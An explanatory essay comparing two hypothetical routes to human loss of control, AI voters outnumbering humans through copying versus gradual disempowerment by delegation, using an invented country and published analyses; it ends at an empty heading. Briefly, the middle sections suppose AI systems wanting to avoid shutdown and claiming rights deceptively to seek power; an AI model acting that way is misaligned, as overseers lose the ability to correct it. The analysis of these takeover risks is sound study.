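# Losing elections to AI voters compared with gradual disempowerment through delegation

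## Two ways AI could come to govern

Humans could lose political control to artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways that don't involve a coup or a war. In the first, AI systems gain the right to vote, come to outnumber human voters, and elect a government that most humans did not choose. In the second, ministers, companies and voters delegate so many decisions to AI systems that elections stop determining much of what happens, even though only humans vote. Writers on AI have described both, mostly in separate places. It is not obvious whether losing elections to AI voters is a separate danger or one form of a wider loss of human influence.

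There is more evidence about delegation than about AI voters, who have never won an election. The case for taking that possibility seriously therefore rests on reasoning about voting rules and software. People delegate decisions to AI systems every day, and researchers can observe this, though humans have not yet lost control of a state that way.

### Terms

A *digital mind* is an AI system, or a brain emulation (a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce a person's brain), that has morally relevant interests or that people widely believe to have them. The definition includes belief because parliaments act on what people believe, and the facts may stay in dispute for a long time. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that the neural networks behind today's AI are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong sort of consciousness for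 personhood. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, think consciousness is the wrong test. They borrow a standard from the political philosopher John Rawls, under which a person is anything with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue its own idea of a good life. They think today's systems fail this test too, but that developers may soon be able to build ones that pass.

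*Enfranchisement* is the grant of a legal right to vote. Emma, an imaginary AI system whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's, illustrates why someone might grant it to an AI. Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that Emma lives under laws and economic rules but has no say over them. She cannot vote or own property, and the company that made her does not let her develop political opinions, in case they anger some of its users. If AI systems like Emma gained the vote and multiplied, the result could be *electoral displacement*, in which humans lose control of government because enfranchised digital minds outvote them under valid rules. This definition excludes fake voters and stuffed ballot boxes, which are forms of fraud that a court can remedy by annulling the result.

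*Delegation* means that a person or institution hands a decision or task to an AI system but keeps formal authority over it. A minister who has an AI system draft a regulation and then signs it has delegated the drafting. If she signs without reading it, she has delegated the substance as well. Delegation doesn't always reduce human control. A person who lets software sort her post, for example, loses none if she can stop tomorrow. But a great deal of delegation might add up to *gradual disempowerment*, a term introduced in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). It means the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many separate steps that replace human participation. It requires no coordinated seizure of power.

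The two outcomes differ in how much formal authority and effective control they leave humans. *Formal authority* is the recognised legal right to decide, and *effective control* is the ability to determine what happens. The British monarch has the formal authority to refuse a bill that Parliament has passed, but no monarch has done so since 1708. Control can also move between groups of humans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a government can gain control at the expense of its people, and that several parties can lose control at the same time without anyone gaining it.

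After gradual disempowerment, human voters would keep formal authority but lack effective control. After electoral displacement, they would still have their individual votes, but an AI majority would have the authority to choose the government, and therefore effective control. This comparison assumes that an elected government can carry out its decisions because officials, police and soldiers obey its lawful orders.

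### One country, two futures

Picture a parliamentary republic called Carrow, with ten million adult voters. The country and all its numbers are invented.

In one future, after years of living and working alongside digital minds, many of Carrow's citizens think it wrong to govern them without giving them a say. Parliament grants the vote to every digital mind running on computers inside the country. When the law takes effect, 50,000 qualify, half a percent of the electorate, and few people worry. Their number then doubles every six months as companies, and digital citizens with money of their own, pay for more copies. After four years there are 12.8 million. If everyone votes, digital citizens cast 56 percent of the ballots. The parties they favour win a majority in parliament, form a government and start to rewrite property and tax law. Officials have counted every human ballot correctly.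 Humans can still march, campaign and vote, but they cannot win an election without persuading digital citizens to join them.

In the other future, Carrow never gives AI systems the vote. The finance ministry first uses an AI system for forecasts, and eventually has it write the budget because its drafts are better and ready overnight. Members of parliament receive a 4,000-page bill and use one AI system to summarize it and another to recommend how to vote. Firms let AI systems pick investments and suppliers, because firms that wait for a human committee lose orders to faster rivals. Voters ask an assistant which party suits them. When the government loses the next election, the new ministers inherit the same systems, get much the same advice, and pass nearly the same budget. They could legally reject the draft, but nobody left in the department knows how to write a budget.

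Kulveit and colleagues describe a state of roughly this kind. Politicians rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Oversight boards survive but may need more AI to check the systems. Humans remain "nominally" sovereign. The country may appear to do well, with less crime, higher tax revenue and better public services, so citizens would have little cause to object. Such a state might also depend on very few suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of business use of large language models through programming interfaces. If Carrow's ministries, firms and voters all used systems from the same few companies, one fault could mislead all of them at once, and checking one source against another would not help much.

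Small parts of the delegating Carrow already exist. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that before the United Kingdom's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5 percent of voters had used AI chatbots to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to it. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to take such advice in the parliamentary election of October 2025. These figures are about consulting AI systems, which is a much weaker form of reliance than obeying them. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare manifestos and then makes up her own mind may well have more control over her vote than before.

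In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, Frazier imagines an extreme version of the practice, in which a state offers its citizens an AI proxy that studies their social media profiles, tax returns and streaming accounts and then fills in their ballots. Every vote would still formally belong to a human, but how much those humans controlled would depend on whether they looked at the ballot before it was cast and on who had designed the proxy.

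The two futures could also happen in sequence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a fictional scenario in which AI systems at first cannot stand for election, so they advise human politicians who all but promise the public that they will rubber-stamp the advice. The economy improves on several measures. Some countries later grant AI systems individual rights, and they run for office themselves. A fictional scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is, but the order of events is plausible because people who have grown used to AI advisers may find AI officeholders a small step.

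### Why copying matters to voting

Raising a human voter takes about eighteen years, while copying a digital mind takes as long as copying the files and finding a machine to run them on. In the Carrow that enfranchised digital minds, every human who voted in the fourth-year election was at least fourteen when the franchise law took effect, so humans had no way to add voters in time except through immigration.

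In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would happen to democratic principles if digital minds had at least the moral status of humans and equal status brought equal political rights. Because software reproduces quickly and exactly, population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. Digital minds could then become an enormous supermajority, and ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over welfare payments and the system of property rights. Shulman and Bostrom present this as a problem for principles that most people accept, and they don't predict that it will happen. *Human Indignity* (2018) says more bluntly that software with civil rights would copy itself until human suffrage became "inconsequential".

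Hardware and electricity limit how fast AIs can be copied, since each copy needs both and somebody has to pay for them. Carrow's six-month doubling time would not hold if chips ran short, or if nobody found it worth running another million minds.

Copying changes who the voters are as well as how many there are. An exact copy starts out with all the opinions of the original, unlike a child, who may not share its parents' politics. A party with enough money could therefore manufacture its own supporters, whom Shulman and Bostrom call "voting-clones". In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

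An artificial person, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe it, could split into any number of identical duplicates at will and merge them back into one, so it is unclear how to count AI voters. If a digital citizen splits into a thousand on the morning of an election and merges again that evening, it might deserve one vote, a thousand, or something in between. The possibility of copying is as much a reason to doubt electoral displacement as to expect it, because a parliament that noticed the problem might hesitate to enfranchise digital minds, or might define "voter" in a way that copying could not exploit.

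Copying also encourages delegation, and more directly. Kulveit and colleagues observe that human expertise takes years of training and can't be duplicated, while replicating an AI system takes only computing power. One good tax-assessing system can be copied to fill ten thousand jobs, and the copies don't need citizenship, interests of their own, or anyone to believe they have interests.

### Where the vote stands now

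No country, state or city is known to have let an AI system vote in a public election. This is based on the absence of reported cases, not a survey of every jurisdiction's laws, but current writing on the subject is consistent with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, writing in July 2026, treat artificial persons as beings that do not yet exist and their votes as a puzzle for future political philosophy. In *Robotic Personhood and Its Potential Impact to Democracy*, Szentgáli-Tóth sorts AI systems into five levels and asks what requirements a robot would have to meet before taking part in elections, as a proposal rather than a description of existing law.

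Ordinary voting rules already exclude AI systems. OSET Institute's *AI Serving Elected Office* goes through Wyoming's election code in a discussion of an AI "candidate" there. The code defines a voter as a US citizen who lives in the state, has registered and will be at least eighteen on election day.

The nearest thing to a non-human voter is a company. NPR's *Did you know companies can vote in Delaware* (2026) reported in August that companies can vote in one Delaware community and that some lawmakers are trying to stop this. A company ordinarily acts through the people who run it, so these are not AI votes. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), however, describes a draft bill in Argentina for a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would own and operate, with human shareholders permitted but not required. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would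 give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. President Javier Milei replied that legal personhood would make AI agents easier to govern, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them.

The Argentine proposal concerns company law, not voting rights. But if a town let companies vote, and its national law let AI agents own and run companies, AI systems could vote there without any legislature having debated whether they should. Nobody has reported a place that does both. In 2018, *Human Indignity* anticipated a version of this, in which AI systems gain legal personhood through a corporate loophole and a legislature later grants them equal rights for the sake of consistency.

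Public opinion is far from supporting any of this. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found that 77 percent of registered American voters want AI always treated as a tool under human control, and that 11 percent, rising to 21 percent among those aged 18 to 29, think advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The question was about rights in general, and support for voting rights would probably be lower. Respondents were also judging machines that few people regard as minds, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would treat a digital neighbour they had known for a decade. A dozen US states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance.

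AI systems may never demand the vote either. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, lists several reasons. People may never build digital minds with the relevant desires. Companies may train digital minds not to claim feelings or rights, to avoid regulators and public controversy. Some digital minds may also have no interest in politics. But an AI system without consciousness might still demand rights because doing so served some purpose of its own.

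### Points of comparison

No published work appears to compare the two routes directly, so this comparison draws on two literatures, one about the moral and legal standing of digital minds and the other about what happens to institutions that replace people with AI. The closest link between them is a single remark in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but warn that some rights could make "gradual or sudden" kinds of takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. They do not say which rights would do this.

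The two routes could differ in five ways, which Carrow roughly illustrates. The first is the cause. In one future, power shifted because a law gave AIs the vote and copying them was cheap. In the other, it shifted because AI drafts were better and convenient to use every day, and because people feared losing orders to a rival. These may be the same cause if parliament would pass the voting law only after humans had already lost much of their influence. The routes could also differ in speed. An AI population can double on a schedule, while ministries may hand over their work one office at a time, but which process would finish sooner is an open question.

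The warning signs also differ, because anyone can track the number of AI voters on an electoral register from month to month, while tracking delegation would mean finding out how many officials can still write a budget unaided, which few governments have a reason to do. The two paths differ in visibility too, meaning what citizens can see once power has moved. Everyone would hear about an election lost to AI voters, but under delegation humans could go on winning elections, which could make a government look healthy even though humans no longer ran it. The final difference is in intervention, meaning where people could still stop or reverse the change. Carrow's parliament could have voted down the franchise law. The Carrow that delegated never had a single decisive vote, though it could in principle have taken back any one task at any time, as long as it still employed people who knew how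 to do the work.

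## The case that winning elections is a separate route

Delegation starts when a machine does a job better, faster or more cheaply than a person. Electoral displacement could start with a digital mind that does nothing better than a person but wants to live as one. Humans might give it the vote because they thought that was fair, and it and its copies would then vote as the law allows. On this view, the two routes have different causes and run through different institutions, and either could happen fully in a country where the other had not started.

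### From wanting freedom to holding office

The electoral route requires five steps in order. Someone creates digital minds that want self-determination, people come to believe that these minds have moral claims, the minds gain the right to vote, their numbers grow, and they win office. If each step had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 3 percent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a low probability would not make this route a form of delegation.

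A digital mind might be a willing servant, content to have an owner, an off switch and no rights. Society might protect such a mind only from cruelty, as it does pets. A self-determining mind would object to being property and would ask for pay, freedom and legal standing. A faithful digital copy of a human would be the second kind of mind, since most humans want these things.

Companies seem to have good reason to build only AIs that are happy to serve, but some customers may want something else. A person looking for a digital friend may find it hollow to befriend a mind that doesn't care how she treats it, and a simulation of her dead husband would be a poor likeness if it didn't mind being switched off. Some people may copy their own minds to live longer, or want a digital child, and few of them would choose to leave out the wish for freedom. Others may object on principle to making minds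 that are happy to serve, because it looks too much like breeding people for servitude.

Developers could also produce self-determining minds by accident. An AI system with long-term goals can pursue them better if nobody switches it off, so training for competence may also produce a wish for independence. Servants with flexible preferences could gradually develop the same wish over many generations of copies. If systems without consciousness claimed rights to further their own goals, the electoral route would overlap with an older worry about AI systems that seek power by deception.

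Recognition is a serious obstacle, because most people today doubt that even a brain emulation could be conscious. If they changed their minds, the case for a vote would draw on principles they already hold. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that Emma's exclusion plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents have a strong interest in shaping the arrangements they live under. The company that made her could appoint an officer to defend her interests, but it runs only a small part of the system she lives under and can't guarantee that every country where her copies work will represent them.

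Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue, without mentioning suffering, that an artificial person who met Rawls's standard would be entitled to full enfranchisement. They don't accept the upheaval this would cause as a reason to deny that such an entity is a person.

Shulman and Bostrom consider several defences of still giving humans a special privilege and find problems with them. Some contract theories would give humans a larger share while humans are the stronger party, but that defence would presumably lapse if the balance of power changed. Communities might be entitled to favour their own members, as states favour citizens over foreigners. But people have used similar reasoning to justify oppression, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether preferring humans to equal digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. A rule that favoured whoever shares our social life wouldn't exclude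 digital minds who work as administrators, advisers or personal assistants, since a citizen might have closer ties to a digital colleague than to a distant human stranger.

Shulman and Bostrom expect manufacturers to keep building hardware for more copies of AI minds as long as the copies earn enough to cover its cost. Owners could delete an older mind and immediately replace it with a fully developed copy of the newest edition. Such replacements could change an electorate's opinions between two elections even if its size stayed the same.

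In their account, the collective claim of digital minds to resources also grows with their numbers. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique of their paper, replies that a large population doesn't show that any one of its members gets more wellbeing from a given resource than a human would. This is a fair objection to part of their argument about welfare, but it barely weakens the argument about elections, because one person, one vote requires only that each digital mind's claim equal a human's. The critique also points out that states pay disabled citizens extra because they need more, so a fair basic income could be higher for humans than for digital minds. That solution is harder to apply to voting, since democracies don't allocate votes by need.

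If digital minds had a majority of votes, they could take office and command the army and the police. Human firms might own AI systems as capable as the digital citizens, but this wouldn't help humans at the polls, because systems that were tools or willing servants would probably have no vote. Digital minds might not need a majority. Some could be more fanatically devoted to a cause than any human has ever been, and a party with such members might beat much larger rivals.

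### Losing control to minds that share human values

Unlike many stories about AI taking power, the electoral route need not assume that the AI wants something humans don't. Humans might voluntarily hand power to minds that share their morals and still lose control of their own future.

Suppose Carrow's digital majority consists of brain emulations who care about wellbeing as much as anyone else. Biological humans need housing, food and medicine, and emulations need chips and electricity. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. A conscientious finance minister would then have a moral reason to spend the budget on emulations.

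If a small group of people each needed a trillion dollars to live well, a decent society would help them up to a point, and might eventually hope, without ill will, that the group would die out peacefully. Digital voters could come to see all biological humans this way, because they would be applying ordinary human values in a world where humans were the expensive minority.

They might also decide to look after humans. If humans took up a tiny fraction of a very large economy, keeping them comfortable would cost almost nothing. Emulations might feel towards biological humans as people feel towards their grandparents, or respect property rights out of habit. Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which humans get 0.01 percent of all resources. They suggest that the total would be so large that, from an ordinary human point of view, this share might be more than 90 percent as good as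 getting everything. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* calls the reasoning behind that figure unclear and suggests that it may rely on extra wealth mattering less to people who already have plenty. Even if the figure is right, humans' comfort would depend on other voters allowing it.

Shared values don't fully separate the two routes, because humans could also lose their influence through delegation while every AI system did exactly what its users asked. But a ministry that hands its budget to software is usually trying to save time or money, while a parliament that gives digital minds the vote may believe that justice requires it. If the parliament later regretted its decision, it would have to take rights away from citizens, and some of its members would think that wrong.

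### Who counts as one voter

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that "one person, one vote" depends on persons being separate and easy to count. Philosophers argue about what makes someone the same person over time, but election officials can ignore the question because each citizen has one body and keeps it. They could not ignore it if the voters included artificial persons that split and merge.

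This is one of their reasons for refusing to extend human rights unchanged to artificial persons. Another is that Rawls designed his principles of justice for beings who benefit from cooperating because they are roughly equal in power, vulnerable to one another and short of resources. An artificial person could be in several places at once, might never die, and could live on computing power and energy, so it might not need human cooperation. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods have no need to live in a city. They conclude that artificial persons would have real claims on the state, but that nobody has yet worked out what those claims are. Humans and artificial persons might share one constitution, or live as two peoples with a treaty between them.

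So a digital mind could have a right to political standing without a right to one ordinary ballot per copy. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, discussed this gap between recognition and the vote in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. He distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a government must consider, from participants, who help make the decisions. Ordinary adult humans are both, but a society with many new kinds of mind would have to decide how many of its stakeholders could also participate.

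Sebo thinks that how to count copies' votes depends on what voting is for. If the aim is to find the truth by gathering many different perspectives, a thousand minds that reason identically would seem to add little to the first one. If the aim is to add up everyone's preferences, each of the thousand copies counts, and the result is worrying only in the way that any tyranny of the majority is. Giving less weight to minds that seem less likely to matter has its own problem, since humans might rank humans higher while AI systems ranked AI systems higher.

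As one fix, Shulman and Bostrom suggest making the creator of a copy share voting power with it. If a citizen made 999 copies of herself, each of the thousand might hold a thousandth of a vote, so she would gain no voting power by copying. They think a rule like this could be fair because humans would accept it for themselves if they could duplicate at will. The rule becomes harder to accept with time, because after twenty years the thousand might have separate careers, friends and opinions, and each would still have only a thousandth of a vote.

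Bostrom and Shulman add, in a list of proposals they call very tentative, that related copies might hold some rights collectively, and that a state could limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication. Limiting their power would remove much of the incentive to make them, but the copies would have done nothing wrong. A contributor to *Ideas wanted: democracy in an em world*, an online discussion of voting by brain emulations, or "ems", sees no good way to license copying. Either unlicensed copies have no rights, which could leave most of the population disenfranchised, or every copy has full rights from the moment it exists, and the government has to find and shut down the underground industry that makes them. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes some of Bostrom and Shulman's points as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as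 if the two had adapted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world it doesn't fit.

The problem of counting AI voters supports the claim that the routes are different, because delegation doesn't raise it. A tax office can run many copies of one system without anyone having to decide whether they are one mind, ten thousand or none.

### Authority and functions

Digital citizens who win an election in Carrow gain the legal power to make laws, including laws about who may vote next time. A human minister who lets software write her budget keeps her powers, and it is part of her job to reject a draft she objects to. But a human general who refuses to obey an elected digital government is starting a coup, and police, courts and foreign governments would all have reason to side with the government.

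But formal authority would give the new government little power if human officials quietly ignored its orders. A constitution might also put some subjects, such as basic property rights, beyond the reach of a simple majority, so winning one election would transfer less power.

Delegated functions can start to look like authority. If a tax office's software issues demands that citizens must pay within thirty days, and an appeal to a human takes a year, most people will treat the demand as the decision. Legally, the office would still have made the decision, and a court could still hold it responsible.

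Despite these complications, the two routes still differ, mainly in who would have to break the rules to restore human control. How much control humans would lose on election day depends instead on how much they had the day before.

### Numbers and performance

If digital minds were as able as the average adult, but no faster and no cheaper to employ, ministries would have little reason to replace their staff with them, and delegation would stall. They could still win an election if they could vote and there were enough of them. AI systems that outperformed every human expert could take over most of the work of the state even if they couldn't vote, and a few such systems might be enough.

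The obvious reply is that nobody would pay to run millions of useless digital minds. If their numbers grow only while they earn enough to cover their running costs, as in Shulman and Bostrom's account, then a large AI electorate would be a sign that AI was good at its work. AI's superiority at work could then lead both to lost elections and to disempowerment through delegation.

This argument is probably right about the most likely way for AI numbers to grow, but it isn't the only way. People who uploaded themselves to live longer would pay for their own survival, and parents of digital children would support them whether or not they were productive. A party with rich donors could pay for AI voters who earned nothing. All of these would cost money, so economic success would still matter, but the money could come from humans.

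Performance also matters inside elections, where an AI candidate might campaign better than any human and win with human votes. That wouldn't be electoral displacement as defined here, because human voters would have chosen the candidate and could choose someone else next time.

### Public decisions

Giving AIs the vote requires a public change in the law. A parliament passes an act or a court publishes a judgment, and people can read it, argue about it and name those responsible. A company that starts following its software's advice on investments doesn't have to announce anything, and its managers probably wouldn't think they had made a political decision.

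AI proxies are a harder case. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a possible system in which each citizen trains a personal AI on her needs and political views, and millions of these proxies debate and vote on laws in one enormous legislature. A proxy could ask its owner to vote directly on the issues she cared about most. AI systems would cast most of the votes, though none of them would have a right to vote.

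A state could try something like this without debating votes for AI. In Frazier's story in The Fulcrum, a state defends AI proxies in a legal fight by citing its constitutional power to decide the manner of elections, the absence of a federal ban, and the fairly common use of proxy voting in colonial America. A candidate replies that the Founders would never have tolerated a vote cast without the voter's active involvement. The proxy's developers argue that it is indistinguishable from the voter, so the question of who voted doesn't arise. If a court accepted that argument, a ruling about procedure could lead to AI systems deciding elections.

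This would still be delegation, because each vote would belong to a human who could take it back, and there couldn't be more votes than humans. But the example shows that a public decision can have effects much broader than the question being decided. The same could be true of enfranchisement. Carrow's parliament knew it was giving the vote to 50,000 digital minds, but the bill didn't mention the 12.8 million who had it four years later.

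### Would human voters see the danger and refuse?

The best reason to doubt that humans will lose elections to AI voters may be that the risk is easy to explain. Polls and the bills against AI personhood in US states already suggest that people would refuse AI systems the vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that many political and civil organisations have endorsed a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which opposes both legal personhood for AI systems and the design of systems that would deserve it. Opinion could change once digital minds exist, and the experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* expected some of the public to support civil rights for them. But voters who could see themselves becoming a minority might well still oppose letting them vote.

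One reply is that courts or other institutions, rather than voters, may decide whether digital minds get rights. Before any legislature has considered the matter, a court could find that an existing statute on personhood or discrimination covers some digital minds. A single ruling might give them rights to due process, wages, contracts and public services, and it could be hard to reverse once people relied on it. Institutions might also adopt a policy in response to one sympathetic case without considering the policy's consequences.

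This reply works better for other rights than for the vote. Children and resident foreigners are legal persons, but most countries don't let them vote in national elections. A ruling that a digital mind could sue its employer wouldn't entitle it to vote. Where election law requires citizenship and a minimum age, a court would have to reinterpret both requirements, and a legislature that disliked the result could try to amend the law.

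Uploads would make a court's job much harder. Suppose a registered voter in Carrow has her brain scanned and emulated, and her body dies. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as an emulation, much as a patient survives a coma. A patient who wakes from a coma can vote again. The emulated woman would be asking to keep a vote she already had, and the state would have to argue that she was dead. If she won, the next case might be about whether a copy of her could vote too.

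Governments could also grant legal status for practical reasons, as Milei's defence of the Argentine bill illustrates, without believing that AI systems have any moral claims. Digital minds with money and lawyers would then be better placed to campaign for the vote. That campaign might fail, but human voters would face it after governments had already made the easier concessions.

Refusing digital minds the vote would also have drawbacks. Those who thought their exclusion unjust could argue publicly for the vote, and if the economy depended on them, they could strike. A government might then give them the vote to end the strike, despite knowing the danger. This transfer of power would be less voluntary than the one described earlier, and it would depend on how much humans already relied on AI.

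These replies show that a majority against AI voting rights might not be enough to prevent them, particularly if uploads came first, but they don't show that refusal is unlikely.

### Would digital citizens vote together?

Human majorities rarely vote as a bloc. Women are a majority of the electorate in many countries, but they don't form a single party. Digital citizens might be even more divided, since Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. In Carrow's fourth-year election, a party with no human support would need 89 percent of the digital vote to win a majority of all ballots. If digital citizens split evenly between two parties, human voters would decide the result.

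Copying could produce the missing unity. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if an AI system's goals don't refer to itself, its copies will all want the same thing. A thousand copies of a mind that wants to save the forests will all vote to save them, but copies of a mind that wants computing time for itself will have a conflict of interest. Someone who wanted to manufacture a voting bloc would presumably copy a mind whose goals don't refer to itself.

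Discipline also matters less as the majority grows. If digital citizens outnumbered humans nine to one, a party could win with 56 percent of the digital vote and no human votes. Parties would also adapt to the new electorate. When two parties compete over a single question, such as how heavily to tax computing, each usually does best by moving towards the voter in the middle. If every digital citizen wanted a lower tax than any human did, that voter would be digital once digital citizens made up more than half the electorate, even if they disagreed with each other about religion or foreign policy.

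But if digital citizens held the same range of opinions as humans, an AI majority would outvote humans only in the sense that right-handed people outvote left-handed people today. Humans would win and lose about as often as anyone else. Electoral displacement requires most digital citizens to disagree with most humans on at least one important question, which could be how much to spend on keeping biological humans alive.

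## The case that elections are one instance of gradual disempowerment

Carrow's digital voters could safely stop paying to keep biological humans alive only if the country no longer needed those humans' work. In that case, before anyone voted, humans had already lost the influence that comes from being needed. On this view, the election only confirmed a change that had already happened in offices and factories. The theory of gradual disempowerment is the fullest account of how such a change could happen.

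### The theory

Kulveit and colleagues build the theory from six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests.
2. Several things keep them that way, including elections, consumers' choices and the systems' need for human work and thought.
3. A system that relies less on people and more on advanced AI will serve people less well.
4. AI systems may take over important roles partly because they pursue their instructions more ruthlessly than humans do, which would make matters worse.
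5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow.
6. Humans could therefore lose their influence bit by bit, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The first claim requires only that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived over the long run. They have, even though governments fight wars and factories pollute rivers.

The second claim combines two kinds of influence. *Explicit control* is influence that people exert on purpose, for example by boycotting or suing. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a conference version of the same paper, gives voting and consumer choice as examples. *Implicit alignment* is the tendency of institutions to serve people because the institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to run schools and hospitals even if no voter asks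 for them, because educated and healthy people earn more.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, thinks implicit alignment matters more. He told 80,000 Hours that people have little direct control over their governments, even in the West. He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free citizens with property made those states rich. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. North Koreans have almost no explicit control over their government, but it still has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

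Explicit control also depends on implicit alignment. If a government loses an election and refuses to leave, officials can stop work and soldiers can disobey. The government has less to fear from such resistance if software runs the offices and robots guard the buildings. Elections could therefore become much weaker without any change in electoral law.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the theory of gradual disempowerment to human voters, whose ballots would gradually count for less, but they do not discuss AI voters. Anyone who wants to treat losing elections to AI voters as an instance of gradual disempowerment would have to supply the missing steps in the argument.

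### Why firms and states would hand over the work

*Competitive pressure* is the disadvantage that firms, states or people suffer if they keep humans in a role when their rivals use AI. Duvenaud accepts the economic argument that, in principle, there will always be some work for people at some wage, since even someone who is worse at everything can specialise in what she is least bad at, but points out that employing people has costs besides their wages. Firms wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds for a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it. Once machines were better surgeons, a hospital that let a human operate would look reckless. Investors would also have less reason to pay for human education if machines gave a better return.

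An 80,000 Hours summary of Kulveit and colleagues describes how AI adoption might go without any system deceiving its users or trying to seize power. A financial firm whose AI system trades better than people makes more money, and politicians with AI advisers win elections. Neither feels disempowered, and their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI systems and the share price collapses, because the systems had the better strategy. Officials discover that they don't understand the software behind public services well enough to change it. People might notice only then that the systems are pursuing measures of success that don't quite match what is good for anyone.

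States also compete with each other, and if educated and politically active citizens no longer made a country richer or stronger, a government that shared power with them would get little in return. Duvenaud also sees a domestic motive for governments to reduce their citizens' influence. People who lived on a basic income from the state would have plenty of free time and could get richer only by campaigning for higher payments to their own group, which would make politics unstable.

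He expects politicians to promise that AI will never take their voters' jobs, and then to find that they can't slow automation. Angry voters would elect someone who made the same promise more forcefully, with the same result. Voters could keep replacing the government, but this wouldn't change the policy they cared about.

Parts of this theory appeared in earlier work. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a society that gets better at achieving whatever it can measure but worse at steering towards what it wants. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, includes harms for which no one company or person is responsible because many contributed. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on what happens when institutions no longer need people.

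### How losses spread

The fifth claim is that losses in one system spread to others, which makes the process hard to reverse. Economic power affects what people read and what governments decide, and changes in culture affect how people work, spend and vote.

In the Carrow that delegated, firms replace their staff with AI, so the treasury collects less tax from wages and depends more on a few AI companies. Ministers start to listen to those companies more than to voters. Citizens spend much of the day talking to AI systems, which also write most of the news, and many come to think of human ministers as amateurs. Parliament drops the rule that an official must approve each benefit decision, since hardly anyone still defends it. More officials lose their jobs, and fewer people could do the work if the country decided to stop delegating it.

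The same connections could protect people instead. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the theory, points out that lost wages don't have to mean lost income for humanity as a whole. Humans would own the AI systems by default and receive the profits, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent. Human customers would still decide which films and newspapers made money, and would have little interest in funding a culture that harmed them. Human wealth might therefore preserve human influence over culture and politics, though a few owners could end up with most of the wealth.

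Kulveit replied in the discussion of that essay that people can receive income in name without controlling it. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from organisations that began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. The king originally had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds, but he can no longer do either. Kulveit also argued that property rights and taxes both depend on the state enforcing them. Someone who loses her savings today can usually earn more. If nobody wanted her work, she would depend entirely on the state to protect her investments or pay her an income.

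He also argued that whoever produces most of a culture shapes what its consumers want. His example was anonymous social media users who have very little money but influence people millions of times richer. The critic answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture. They would, but ownership may not help much, because a company that competes for attention will probably tell its systems to attract it. Duvenaud makes a similar point about clickbait, whose producers know what they are doing but lose viewers if they make something better.

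### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Humans would suffer *relative disempowerment* if their share of wealth or influence fell, even if each of them lived better than before. They would suffer *absolute disempowerment* if they lost things they already had or needed, such as food, housing or physical safety.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that this is not always bad. The aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, and few people think that was bad. Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he knows, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

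He expects something similar with AI. Most people would live well at first, because goods and services would get cheaper while the machine economy grew. The danger would come later, when land or energy became scarce again and others began to see the human share as "criminally decadent".

An electoral majority is relative by definition, and humans in Carrow lost theirs without anyone having to become poorer. If digital citizens governed generously, humans might never become worse off in absolute terms, so calling the election an instance of disempowerment doesn't establish how badly it would turn out for them.

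### From dependence to votes for AI

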